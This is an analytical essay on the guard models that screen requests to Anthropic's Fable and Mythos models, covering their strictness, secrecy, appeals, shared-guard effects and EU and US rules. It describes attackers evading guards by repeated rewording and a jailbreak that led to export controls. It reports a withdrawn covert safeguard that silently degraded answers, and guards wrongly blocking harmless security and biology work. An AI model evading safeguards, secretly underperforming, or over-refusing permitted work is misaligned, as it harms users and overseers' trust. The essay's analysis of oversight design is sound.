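Since June 2026 Anthropic has offered one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the November versions, says both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields. Both cost the same, but approved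 customers can use Mythos for some work that Fable's safeguards block.

The safeguards are guard models, which Anthropic described when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker Claude model answers it and the user sees a notice. They also look for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. The launch post doesn't specify whether these guards follow a written policy or learned what to flag from labelled examples. The case is therefore good evidence of what control over a guard allows, but weaker evidence about prompts.

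The guards also affect work they aren't meant to stop. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. For the 5.2 models, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points on a different benchmark, which tests scientific tasks (74.6% for Fable, 75.3% for Mythos).

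Anthropic also has wide discretion over how strict the guards are. It made Fable 5's guards stricter than it thought ideal so that it could release the model sooner, and the guards sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 said that the company had chosen a "wider safety margin" on cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and that the guards would continue to block some harmless uses.

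Somebody has to make choices like these, because a guard always has some level of strictness, and an operator that doesn't set it keeps the level that training produced. Anthropic's choice in June was also defensible. The company feared that the model could help skilled attackers with dangerous biological research, and its early data showed the guards firing in fewer than 5% of sessions. But the need for a decision doesn't settle who should make it or whose interests should count. Anthropic decided both the release date and the strictness, though biologists bore much of the burden of an early release.

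Anthropic discloses which fields the guards cover, why it made them strict, how often they fire and what happens to a flagged request. The launch post doesn't give the guards' definitions, their thresholds or the share of harmless requests they flag. The 5% figure counts correct and mistaken flags together, so readers can't work out the false-alarm rate from it.

### How much of the control lies in training?

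Writing a guard's prompt may give operators less control over agents than feared, because LLM judges often follow their training when a policy contradicts it. Alloula and colleagues conclude that people who intend to apply their own policy will end up applying a frontier lab's. If they are right, whoever trains the model has more control than whoever writes the prompt, and outsiders won't find the main source of control by studying prompts.

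The argument is sound for familiar harms, but operators still have plenty of power in other cases. Most of the same judges followed the rule against ball sports, so an operator can probably forbid something new more easily than it can permit something the model has learned to treat as dangerous. A secret rule against questions about a rival company would be one of the easier rules to impose. So would many rules about agents' actions, such as which servers an agent may contact, because training can't have taught the model which servers a particular company trusts. This is less certain for dedicated guards, two of which did badly with the ball-sports rule.

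An operator may also be able to make a guard stricter just by rewording its policy, as Zhang did with an LLM judge. So even if a guard keeps using its maker's definition of danger, the operator may be able to make it flag more or less of what fits that definition.

The choices a guard's makers train into it reach further than any one operator's prompt. Alloula and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked together on a standard list of 13 hazard categories for safety benchmarks. Guards from different companies may therefore draw similar lines even when their operators write different policies. But retraining a model takes data, computing power and usually several people, while a single employee can change a prompt in minutes, as happened with Grok's system prompt.

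In the case of Fable, the distinction matters less. Anthropic is both the maker and the operator, and it also decides who is exempt.

### What secrecy protects

Writing a guard's rules in a prompt instead of training them into its weights should make them easier to check. Anyone who has the prompt can read it and compare it with last month's version, which nobody can do with billions of numerical weights. An operator that went back to trained classifiers to avoid criticism would therefore make its rules harder to examine.

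However, this benefits only people who have the prompt's text. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reports that most companies that build large general-purpose models keep their system prompts confidential. It also describes a "prompt stack", in which a model's maker, an application developer and a user each add instructions without full sight of the others'. Its review of 287 papers found contradictory claims about how reliably such instructions control behaviour, though most of these instructions steer the model doing the task, not a separate guard. Outsiders who obtained a guard's prompt would still have to test it to see what it does.

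Companies have a serious reason to keep some guard policies secret, because someone planning a cyberattack could use the text to write a request that falls just outside the rules. This reason is stronger for Fable's guards, whose users may be trying to get past them, than for the guard in Claude Code's auto mode. A programmer who turns on auto mode wants the guard to catch the agent's mistakes and has little to gain by fooling it. Anthropic therefore risks less by publishing those rules, though someone writing a hostile web page could also read them.

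Hiding the text doesn't stop an attacker from learning by trial and error. Suppose that one rewording in a hundred gets past a guard, and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts then has a good chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The attacker only needs to see whether the guard blocked each attempt, not to read the policy. An operator can make the attack harder by watching for accounts with many blocked requests, or by hiding the verdict as well as the policy.

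Anthropic launched Fable 5 with another safeguard, against requests to help develop frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description, which covers work such as building the infrastructure for large training runs. When this safeguard fired, Fable still answered, but less well, and Anthropic did not tell the user about the verdict. The original system card listed modifying the prompt and making adjustments inside the model among the possible methods. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

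Researchers found the passage in the 319-page system card within hours and objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, while an invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and released quickly, with very few false positives. Anthropic now called the decision to use an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". In the rest of the statement, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz), it warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved them.

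Openness therefore has drawbacks, some of them for harmless users. But the hidden version was worse for each person it caught. A researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it or conclude that the idea itself was bad, whereas with a notice they could turn to another model or write the code by hand.

Secrecy also failed to protect Fable's other guards. Before the launch, an outside bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of request. Within weeks of the launch, a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls on the model. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Secrecy may still have helped, because attackers who had the guards'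 definitions might have succeeded sooner.

### How a blocked user can object

People can object to a guard's action only if they know about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised in June, says the company's own apps will notify users when a guard acts. Software that calls the model directly receives a reason for the refusal, with a category. But a category like "cybersecurity" may not help the user work out what was wrong with the request.

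*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes such a case from April, before Fable existed. Helton had asked Claude Code to help find interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of their code. Helton received an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, with "violative cyber content" given as the reason and a link to a form.

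People who believe that a guard has blocked a legitimate use can fill in the form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, to apply for an adjustment under the company's Cyber Verification Program. This is closer to a licence than to an appeal, because a successful applicant gets a looser guard while everyone else stays under the same rule. The programme has had three tiers of access since October, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that it isn't available on the free plan. Without it, anyone can still have Claude review their own code or fix known security problems, but Anthropic warns that the guards may interrupt other security work, including malware analysis.

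People who reach the model through another company's product can face a further obstacle. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a developer of security software complains that Anthropic's filter stopped most of their prompts. When they named Cursor on Anthropic's form, Anthropic referred them to Cursor for access. Cursor said it was still working on providing that access and would offer it to enterprise teams first. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but in this case neither company gave the developer a way to get the block reviewed.

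For a while, biologists had even less choice. In September, R&D World reported that access to Mythos for the life sciences was invitation-only and limited to selected American organisations, under a programme developed with the US government. By November, researchers could apply for access.

Public protest has worked faster than any of these forms, at least in the case of the hidden safeguard. Anthropic also answers to governments. In June, according to Techzine, the US government ordered it to stop distributing certain models to foreign users without a licence, and the company withdrew Fable 5 from public availability. Its control over the guards is therefore partly accountable. But the government acted because of a jailbreak, in which the guards let too much through. That kind of pressure gives an operator a reason to be stricter, and doesn't help someone whose harmless request the guard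 blocks.

### Why a shared guard's mistakes fall on the same people

A guard's wrongful block matters more if the person can't go elsewhere. Suppose 100,000 people each try one harmless task with agents at five services, and each service's guard wrongly blocks 5% of them. If all five services use the same guard and policy prompt, and the guard always gives the same verdict on the same request, it blocks the same 5,000 people at every service and never blocks the other 95,000.

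Now suppose that each service has its own guard, and that the guards' errors are unrelated. The chance that all five block the same person is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. More people run into a block somewhere, but almost certainly nobody runs into one everywhere. The table shows how many people each arrangement affects. Its last column assumes that all five guards have trouble with the same 10,000 people, perhaps because their work uses the vocabulary of hacking, and that each guard blocks a random half of them.

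| Services that block a person | One shared guard | Five guards, unrelated errors | Five guards, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95,000 | 77,378 | 90,312 |
| One | 0 | 20,363 | 1,563 |
| Two to four | 0 | 2,259 | 7,812 |
| All five | 5,000 | 0 | 313 |

The total number of blocks is 25,000 in every column, so sharing a guard doesn't create more mistakes, but all of them affect the same 5,000 people. With separate guards, someone wrongly blocked by one usually gets a correct verdict from another, and in that sense the errors partly cancel.

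The last column is probably the most realistic for separate guards, since they learn from similar data and similar lists of harms. They still shut out only one-sixteenth as many people as the shared guard does. Mistakes caused by wording may overlap less than in that column, since Weng and colleagues' rewordings mostly flipped verdicts on different cases for different LLM judges. If dedicated guards behave the same way, a phrase in a shared policy prompt that causes mistakes everywhere under a single guard would cause them in only one place under separate guards.

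Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is the most accurate one available. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, using either their own evaluator or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately than either evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list, which contains the same errors. Its own evaluator would add new information. Under some conditions, each firm's best choice is the algorithm, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own evaluators.

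That result depends on competition for a limited pool of candidates, which guards don't involve, but the incentive still applies. An operator that picks the most accurate guard on the market benefits from its accuracy but doesn't bear the harm to a person who finds that every other service has picked the same one.

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anybody, but that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when algorithms exclude the same person from a broad range of opportunities. For example, a guard might refuse a security consultant's requests only because of how someone phrased its prompt. This is a nuisance if it happens at one service, but the consultant could lose their work if it happens at every service. Creel and Hellman suggest introducing some randomness, so that the same people don't lose out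 each time. This suits hiring better than guards, because an attacker could repeat a request until it got through by chance.

Social networks faced an earlier form of this problem. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic Content Moderation*, describe a shared database in which Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Microsoft kept digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. One company's label could lead the others to remove a file too, and outsiders could not inspect the database.

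Fable's guards already apply well beyond Anthropic's own apps, as the complaint from Cursor illustrates. But a blocked user can try another company's model, and several are close to Fable on ordinary work. The breadth condition therefore holds within one company's models and the products built on them, but only partly across the market.

### When agents may need common rules

The freedom to go elsewhere helps attackers as much as it helps the consultant. Suppose that a guard misses 10% of requests for help with a biological weapon. With one shared guard, an attacker who tries five services has a 10% chance of success. With five guards whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them fails is

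1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

If a single success is enough to cause a disaster, separate guards are much worse than a shared one, because a harmful request only has to get past the most permissive guard on a given day. Agents make this problem more pressing, since software can very easily try hundreds of services.

The comparison is closer when harm grows with each service an attacker gets through. A fraudster who tries all five gets through an average of 0.5 services under either arrangement. But with a shared guard, any gap they find works at all five, so serious losses become rarer and larger.

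A shared guard is also easier to correct, because somebody who proves that a rule is mistaken has to persuade only one operator, and one team of auditors can examine the policy. It may also be better tested. Detecting a small rise in false alarms can take more than a thousand safe items, which a large operator can collect but a small company may not be able to. Five badly tested guards could each wrongly block far more than 5% of people, and their independence would then do little to help those people.

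These are strong reasons for common rules, but one company doesn't have to write the rules alone or hide them. Services could agree on a published prohibition and each enforce it with a different guard. The guards would make different mistakes, so attackers could still try one service after another until a guard failed. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm. A single strict guard makes most sense where one successful attack could kill many people and few harmless requests look similar. Thousands of people ask about malware for good reasons, so shutting them out of every service would be a much larger part of the total harm.

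### From power to misuse

An operator misuses a guard by using it for a purpose the operator couldn't defend to the people affected. Fable's limits on developing frontier models are the closest thing to a test case, because Anthropic, the operator, was restricting work that could help its competitors and so had an interest in the outcome.

Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as saying that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while undermining others who tried to do the same. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science".

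Anthropic gave a different reason in its system card. It was concerned that the model could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it described the guards as a way to enforce that rule against those most willing to break it. It expected the guards to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected.

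The blocked requests don't show which account is right, because a company that wanted to slow a dangerous race and one that wanted to hold back its rivals could both write this rule. Limits on Anthropic's own use of the model would be better evidence of the first motive, but the reason Anthropic gave concerned other developers. The record shows a conflict of interest and a period of concealment, but not that safety was a pretext. Anthropic also described the safeguard in a public document, which it would have had little reason to do if it meant to deceive everyone.

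The estimate of 0.03% of traffic isn't much reassurance either, because an average over all users doesn't show how the blocks are distributed. If people who build training systems send 0.1% of all requests, and all the blocks fall on them, the guards would affect 30% of their requests.

Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach warn that automated moderation can make political decisions look technical. A decision about who may build advanced AI is as political as any decision a social network makes about speech, but words like "safeguard" and "trigger" make it sound technical. The dispute in June brought this decision into the open, but despite the apology, Anthropic kept the restriction and only stopped concealing it. Requests to help develop frontier models now go visibly to a weaker model. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

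## What would make guard prompts accountable?

The easiest way to hold an operator accountable for its guard is to publish the policy prompt, since the text already exists and anyone could read it. Governments have begun to ask for the system prompts of chat models for much the same reason. *Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, points out that these requests assume a reader can infer the author's intent from a prompt and predict the model's behaviour from it.

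A literature review covering 2022 to 2025 narrowed 923 records to 287 papers and collected their claims about standing instructions, mostly instructions to the model that does the task. It sorted the claims by eight goals, including alignment, stability, security and ease of auditing. For every goal, some papers claim that instructions help and others claim that they fail or do harm. For example, some report that stating values in a prompt makes unsafe outputs rarer, while others find models unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety instructions. Researchers also disagree about whether long, specific prompts work better than short ones.

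These claims could all be true of different models and tasks. The review sorts claims without weighing the experiments behind them, so it can't show how often prompts work. But a regulator can't tell which of these cases applies by reading a single prompt. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a company satisfies the rule by disclosing a carefully worded prompt while the model behaves differently.

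Reading a guard's prompt may not show how the guard will behave. DynaGuard still called most conversations unsafe after researchers deleted the rule those conversations broke, and the effect of an automatically tuned prompt may not be clear from its wording. Publishing the prompt is still useful because it shows outsiders what to test.

### What the law asks for

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh found only eight policy documents that address standing instructions. One, a draft testing guide from Singapore, proposes checking how a system prompt affects behaviour, including whether it makes an application filter too much. The American and European documents rely more on disclosure.

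In the United States, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), limits federal agencies to buying language models developed to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can show it is open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, or by providing specifications, evaluations or other documents instead.

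The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns the order into guidance. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may ask for system prompts if they need more information. They may also ask which types of output the safety filters restrict, and which classifiers a vendor has added to another company's model. An agency could therefore learn that a guard exists and roughly what it blocks, but the guidance doesn't specifically mention the guard's instructions or require anyone to publish what the agency learns. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

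A contract clause that the General Services Administration proposed in June 2026 would extend the neutrality principles further. Its requirements would pass down the supply chain to developers and operators that have no direct contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). These might include a company that supplies only a guard, though the clause mainly concerns government data and biased outputs.

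The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Under the chapter's text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report includes the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and "the system prompt". One model can have many system prompts. Grok's chat prompt, for example, has a rule about political questions that the prompt for outside developers lacks. The Code doesn't specify which prompts the report must include, but Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that it must include those of all the provider's own products. Chan thinks the Code probably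 doesn't cover prompts written by other companies that build on the model.

A separate guard counts as a safety measure under the Code, which gives the filtering of inputs and outputs as an example. The provider's report has to describe every such measure and its limitations, but a provider could probably do this without including the guard's policy prompt. The Code also puts much more weight on misses than on false alarms, such as blocking too many biologists, because it covers large-scale risks like help with biological weapons.

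The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) pays more attention to the person whose content a classifier blocks. Its main duties on moderation are:

| Duty | Who has it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly report (Article 15) | Services that carry or store users' content, except small firms | Indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation |
| Reasons (Article 17) | Services that store users' content | An explanation to the user, including any use of automation |
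| Complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms, except small firms | A free internal review that software can't decide alone |
| Outside review (Article 21) | Online platforms, except small firms | A certified dispute body, whose decision isn't binding |

The error rate in the yearly report can be almost meaningless. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts break a platform's rules. A guard that flags nothing has an error rate of only 1%. A guard that catches 800 of the violations but wrongly flags 4% of the other posts has an error rate of 4.2%, even though the first guard catches no violations at all. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that real accountability needs recall (the share of violations caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). In this example, recall is 0% for the first guard and 80% for the second, but the second guard's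 precision is only 17%. Davy doubts that the basic reports will include these measures, but thinks that closer scrutiny of the largest platforms may bring them out.

If a social network used gpt-oss-safeguard to remove posts, the Act would give a user whose post was removed the right to be told why and to complain, but not the right to see the policy prompt. The complaint and dispute rules apply only to platforms that spread users' content to the public. They don't cover a guard that stops a coding agent's command on a programmer's laptop, or one that blocks a request in a private chat. Other parts of the Act may apply to some chatbots, such as those that also work as search engines.

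None of these American or European rules requires an operator to publish a guard's policy prompt.

### What companies already publish

Some companies publish more than these rules require. Chan's March 2026 brief lists the system prompts that were then public, and the table adds to that list the guard policies that companies have released.

| Company | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System prompts for Claude's web and phone apps; default rules of the Claude Code guard | Definitions used by Fable's guards, at least in the launch post |
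| xAI | System prompts for Grok's chat assistant, its X bot and its developer interface | At least one instruction that xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025 |
| OpenAI | Default policy of the Codex reviewer; six policies on teenagers' safety | System prompts; other internal policies |

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced the six policies in March. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI wrote them as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, with advice from outside groups including Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation.

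This disclosure is unusually complete because the guard can be downloaded too. A parents' group could run the policy on body ideals over a thousand messages about dieting, see which ones the guard flags, then change a sentence and run it again. But OpenAI encourages developers to adapt the policies, and those who do can keep their versions secret. OpenAI also says the policies don't reflect the full extent of its internal ones, so they are better evidence of what it recommends to other companies than of how it screens its own users.

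### What users want to see and change

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 people about the system prompts of chat assistants. Of these, 68% definitely wanted some transparency and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when the assistant gives medical or legal advice. One participant became curious about the prompt whenever the assistant refused an innocent request. The full text was the most popular form of disclosure, with 27% of choices, followed by a summary with 23%. When asked about timing, 60% wanted this information when they first used a system, and 55% wanted it when the system changed.

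Participants were more cautious about control. Although 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, only 8% wanted to edit it without restriction. The most popular choice, at 20%, was to set preferences and leave the writing to someone else. Some worried about misuse, and others doubted they could predict what their edits would do.

People were more comfortable with safety and compliance instructions than with any other kind, but when they chose which topics to see, they chose this one slightly more often than any other. Evidently, people can accept that an assistant needs safety rules and still want to read them.

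The survey had no questions about separate guards. Also, 44% of the participants used AI at least daily, so they may care more about prompts than most people do. They could ask for disclosure without giving anything up, and many might never read it. Still, participants wanted to hear about updates, and neither the American guidance nor the EU's Code requires a company to tell users when it edits a prompt.

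### A dated log with test results

An operator could keep a public log of every edit to the policy prompt, with the date, the reason and who approved it. According to Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans to use similar change controls for the models, prompts and data in a trial where language models evaluate procurement applications. If a guard seemed to have become stricter, an outsider could check the log to see whether the prompt had been edited beforehand.

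A log is only useful if it is complete, and the public history of Grok's prompts wasn't. To check the system prompts that companies submit to the AI Office, Chan suggests asking the company whether they are current, comparing them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, and requesting documents on how the company prevents unauthorised edits. The comparison would probably work less well for guards, because many return only a verdict, which makes their prompts hard to extract.

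Operators could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version of a guard prompt instead of the text itself. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters even a comma, so auditors who later received the text in confidence could confirm that nobody had changed it since. They would still need access to the running system to confirm that the guard was using that text. Outsiders with a complete record of the prompts could also miss a change in the underlying model or the threshold, unless the operator recorded those too.

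People can't tell which edits matter just by reading them, as Zhang showed with near-identical instructions to an LLM judge. The entry for each edit should therefore include detection and false-alarm rates for each threat category, measured on the same items before and after the change. An overall rate isn't enough because it could barely change even if wrongful blocks tripled for a small group such as security workers.

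Even with these results, some problems could go unnoticed. If the test set contained no questions about a rival company, the results wouldn't reveal a rule against such questions. Harm to a group that cuts across the categories, such as people who write in Amharic, could also go unnoticed. And if the operator chooses the items and labels, it can tune the prompt until those results look good.

The EU's Code requires a changelog for the provider's report, but not for the guard prompt. The provider has to update the report if the case for accepting the model's risks has materially weakened, and usually every six months for its most capable models. An edit to the guard prompt that let more attacks through could trigger an update, but one that only blocked more harmless requests probably wouldn't.

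### Access for outside testers

Outside testers can choose their own items, including ones the operator would rather avoid. Zornetta (2026) argues that disclosures by online platforms must be independently verifiable, because critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, which Zornetta considers one of the Act's most significant innovations.

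The EU's Code has a comparable rule for the most advanced models, with an exception for models that are about as safe as an earlier one. Providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators could send the same requests to both versions. But the less protected version may also lack the refusals the provider trained into the model, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the guard's effect. To measure that effect, evaluators would need a version with only the guard switched off.

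The Code also forbids providers from retaliating against evaluators who follow its rules. People who test guards need this protection because sending hundreds of borderline requests makes them look like attackers, and they could lose their accounts. The Code also normally forbids providers from delaying evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Testers can do more if they also have the policy prompt. They could spot a rule against questions about a rival company in minutes and then measure how many requests it blocks, whereas without the text they would have to guess which company to ask about. But testers don't see real traffic, and their results describe the guard only on the day of the test. An operator could change the prompt later the same day, so a substantial edit in the log should trigger a new test.

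### Appeals

Appeals reveal some of the cases that testers miss, and the people who appeal often know their own work better than the operator does. The Digital Services Act's procedure (a statement of reasons, then a complaint, then review by an outside body) would suit someone who has lost access to a model they use for research. It is too slow for a programmer whose agent has just stopped halfway through a task. Codex's one-time retry is more useful in that case, and a slower review can follow to check whether the rule itself was wrong.

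Appeals are a poor measure of a guard's accuracy, and Davy makes the same point about platforms' counts of removals and appeals. Suppose a guard blocks 10,000 requests, 100 people appeal and 60 win. Even if every appeal decision is correct, the share of wrongful blocks could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%, because nobody has checked the other 9,900. An operator can narrow this range at little expense by having people review a random sample of the unappealed blocks.

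Appeals also reveal only false alarms, because users don't complain when a guard lets their dangerous request through. An operator that revised its prompt only in response to appeals would gradually make the guard too lenient. The operator also needs to test the guard on unsafe items to find the ones it misses.

### Filters that people write themselves

Another option is to let the people affected write the prompt. *Promptimizer* is designed for this, although it filters social media comments, not requests to an agent. The user describes what to catch and labels some examples. The software then groups the filter's mistakes by likely cause and proposes edits.

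In a lab study of *Promptimizer*, 16 students each built a filter for YouTube comments about politics or food. They refined it themselves, and a standard optimiser separately refined the same starting filter. Both versions then judged 100 comments that the student had labelled. The published table gives an average F1 of 0.756 for the students' versions and 0.749 for the automatic ones. These values can't be right, because F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, which was about 0.66 for both. The table probably swaps the F1 and accuracy columns. Either way, the two methods scored within a percentage point of each other.

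All 16 students preferred to refine the filter themselves. They found their own edits easier to understand than the automatic ones, although the work was mentally demanding. Ten YouTube creators then spent three weeks using the method on comments on their own videos, and all of them built working filters. Six kept using the tool or were interested in doing so.

So people can take over some of this work without an obvious loss of accuracy. Whether they should depends on who a mistake would harm. A programmer deciding which files an agent may delete suffers most of the harm from a bad rule, and Claude Code already lets programmers add their own rules. Guards against harm to other people can't work this way, because somebody who wants help with a weapon would write a permissive filter. Even on YouTube, the method only moves power from the platform to the creator. The people whose comments the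 creator hides still can't read the filter or object to it.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

In Neumann, Pi and Singh's survey, 73% of participants accepted security risks as a valid argument against publishing system prompts, and 89% wanted at least some transparency. These views are compatible because some parts of a policy prompt are far more useful to an attacker than others.

Exact thresholds and worked examples close to the boundary are probably the most dangerous details to publish. The list of topics a guard covers, its false-alarm rates, the dates of changes and the rules for exemptions would help an attacker much less, and they include most of what a blocked user needs. Some rules, such as a ban on questions about a rival company, don't protect anyone from an attack, so keeping them secret adds no security.

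An operator could therefore publish the general rules and the test results, and give the full prompt only to auditors or a regulator. The EU's Code already works roughly like this for system prompts, which go to the AI Office without necessarily becoming public. The public would have to trust the auditors, but that is still better than trusting only the operator.

Operators could also measure how much keeping the policy prompt secret protects them. They could hire testers to attack the guard, give the prompt to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two halves' success rates. There seems to be no published experiment like this on a guard model. If testers with the prompt did much better, the operator would have a good reason to withhold at least part of it, but if both halves did about equally well in a large enough test, security would be a poor reason for secrecy.
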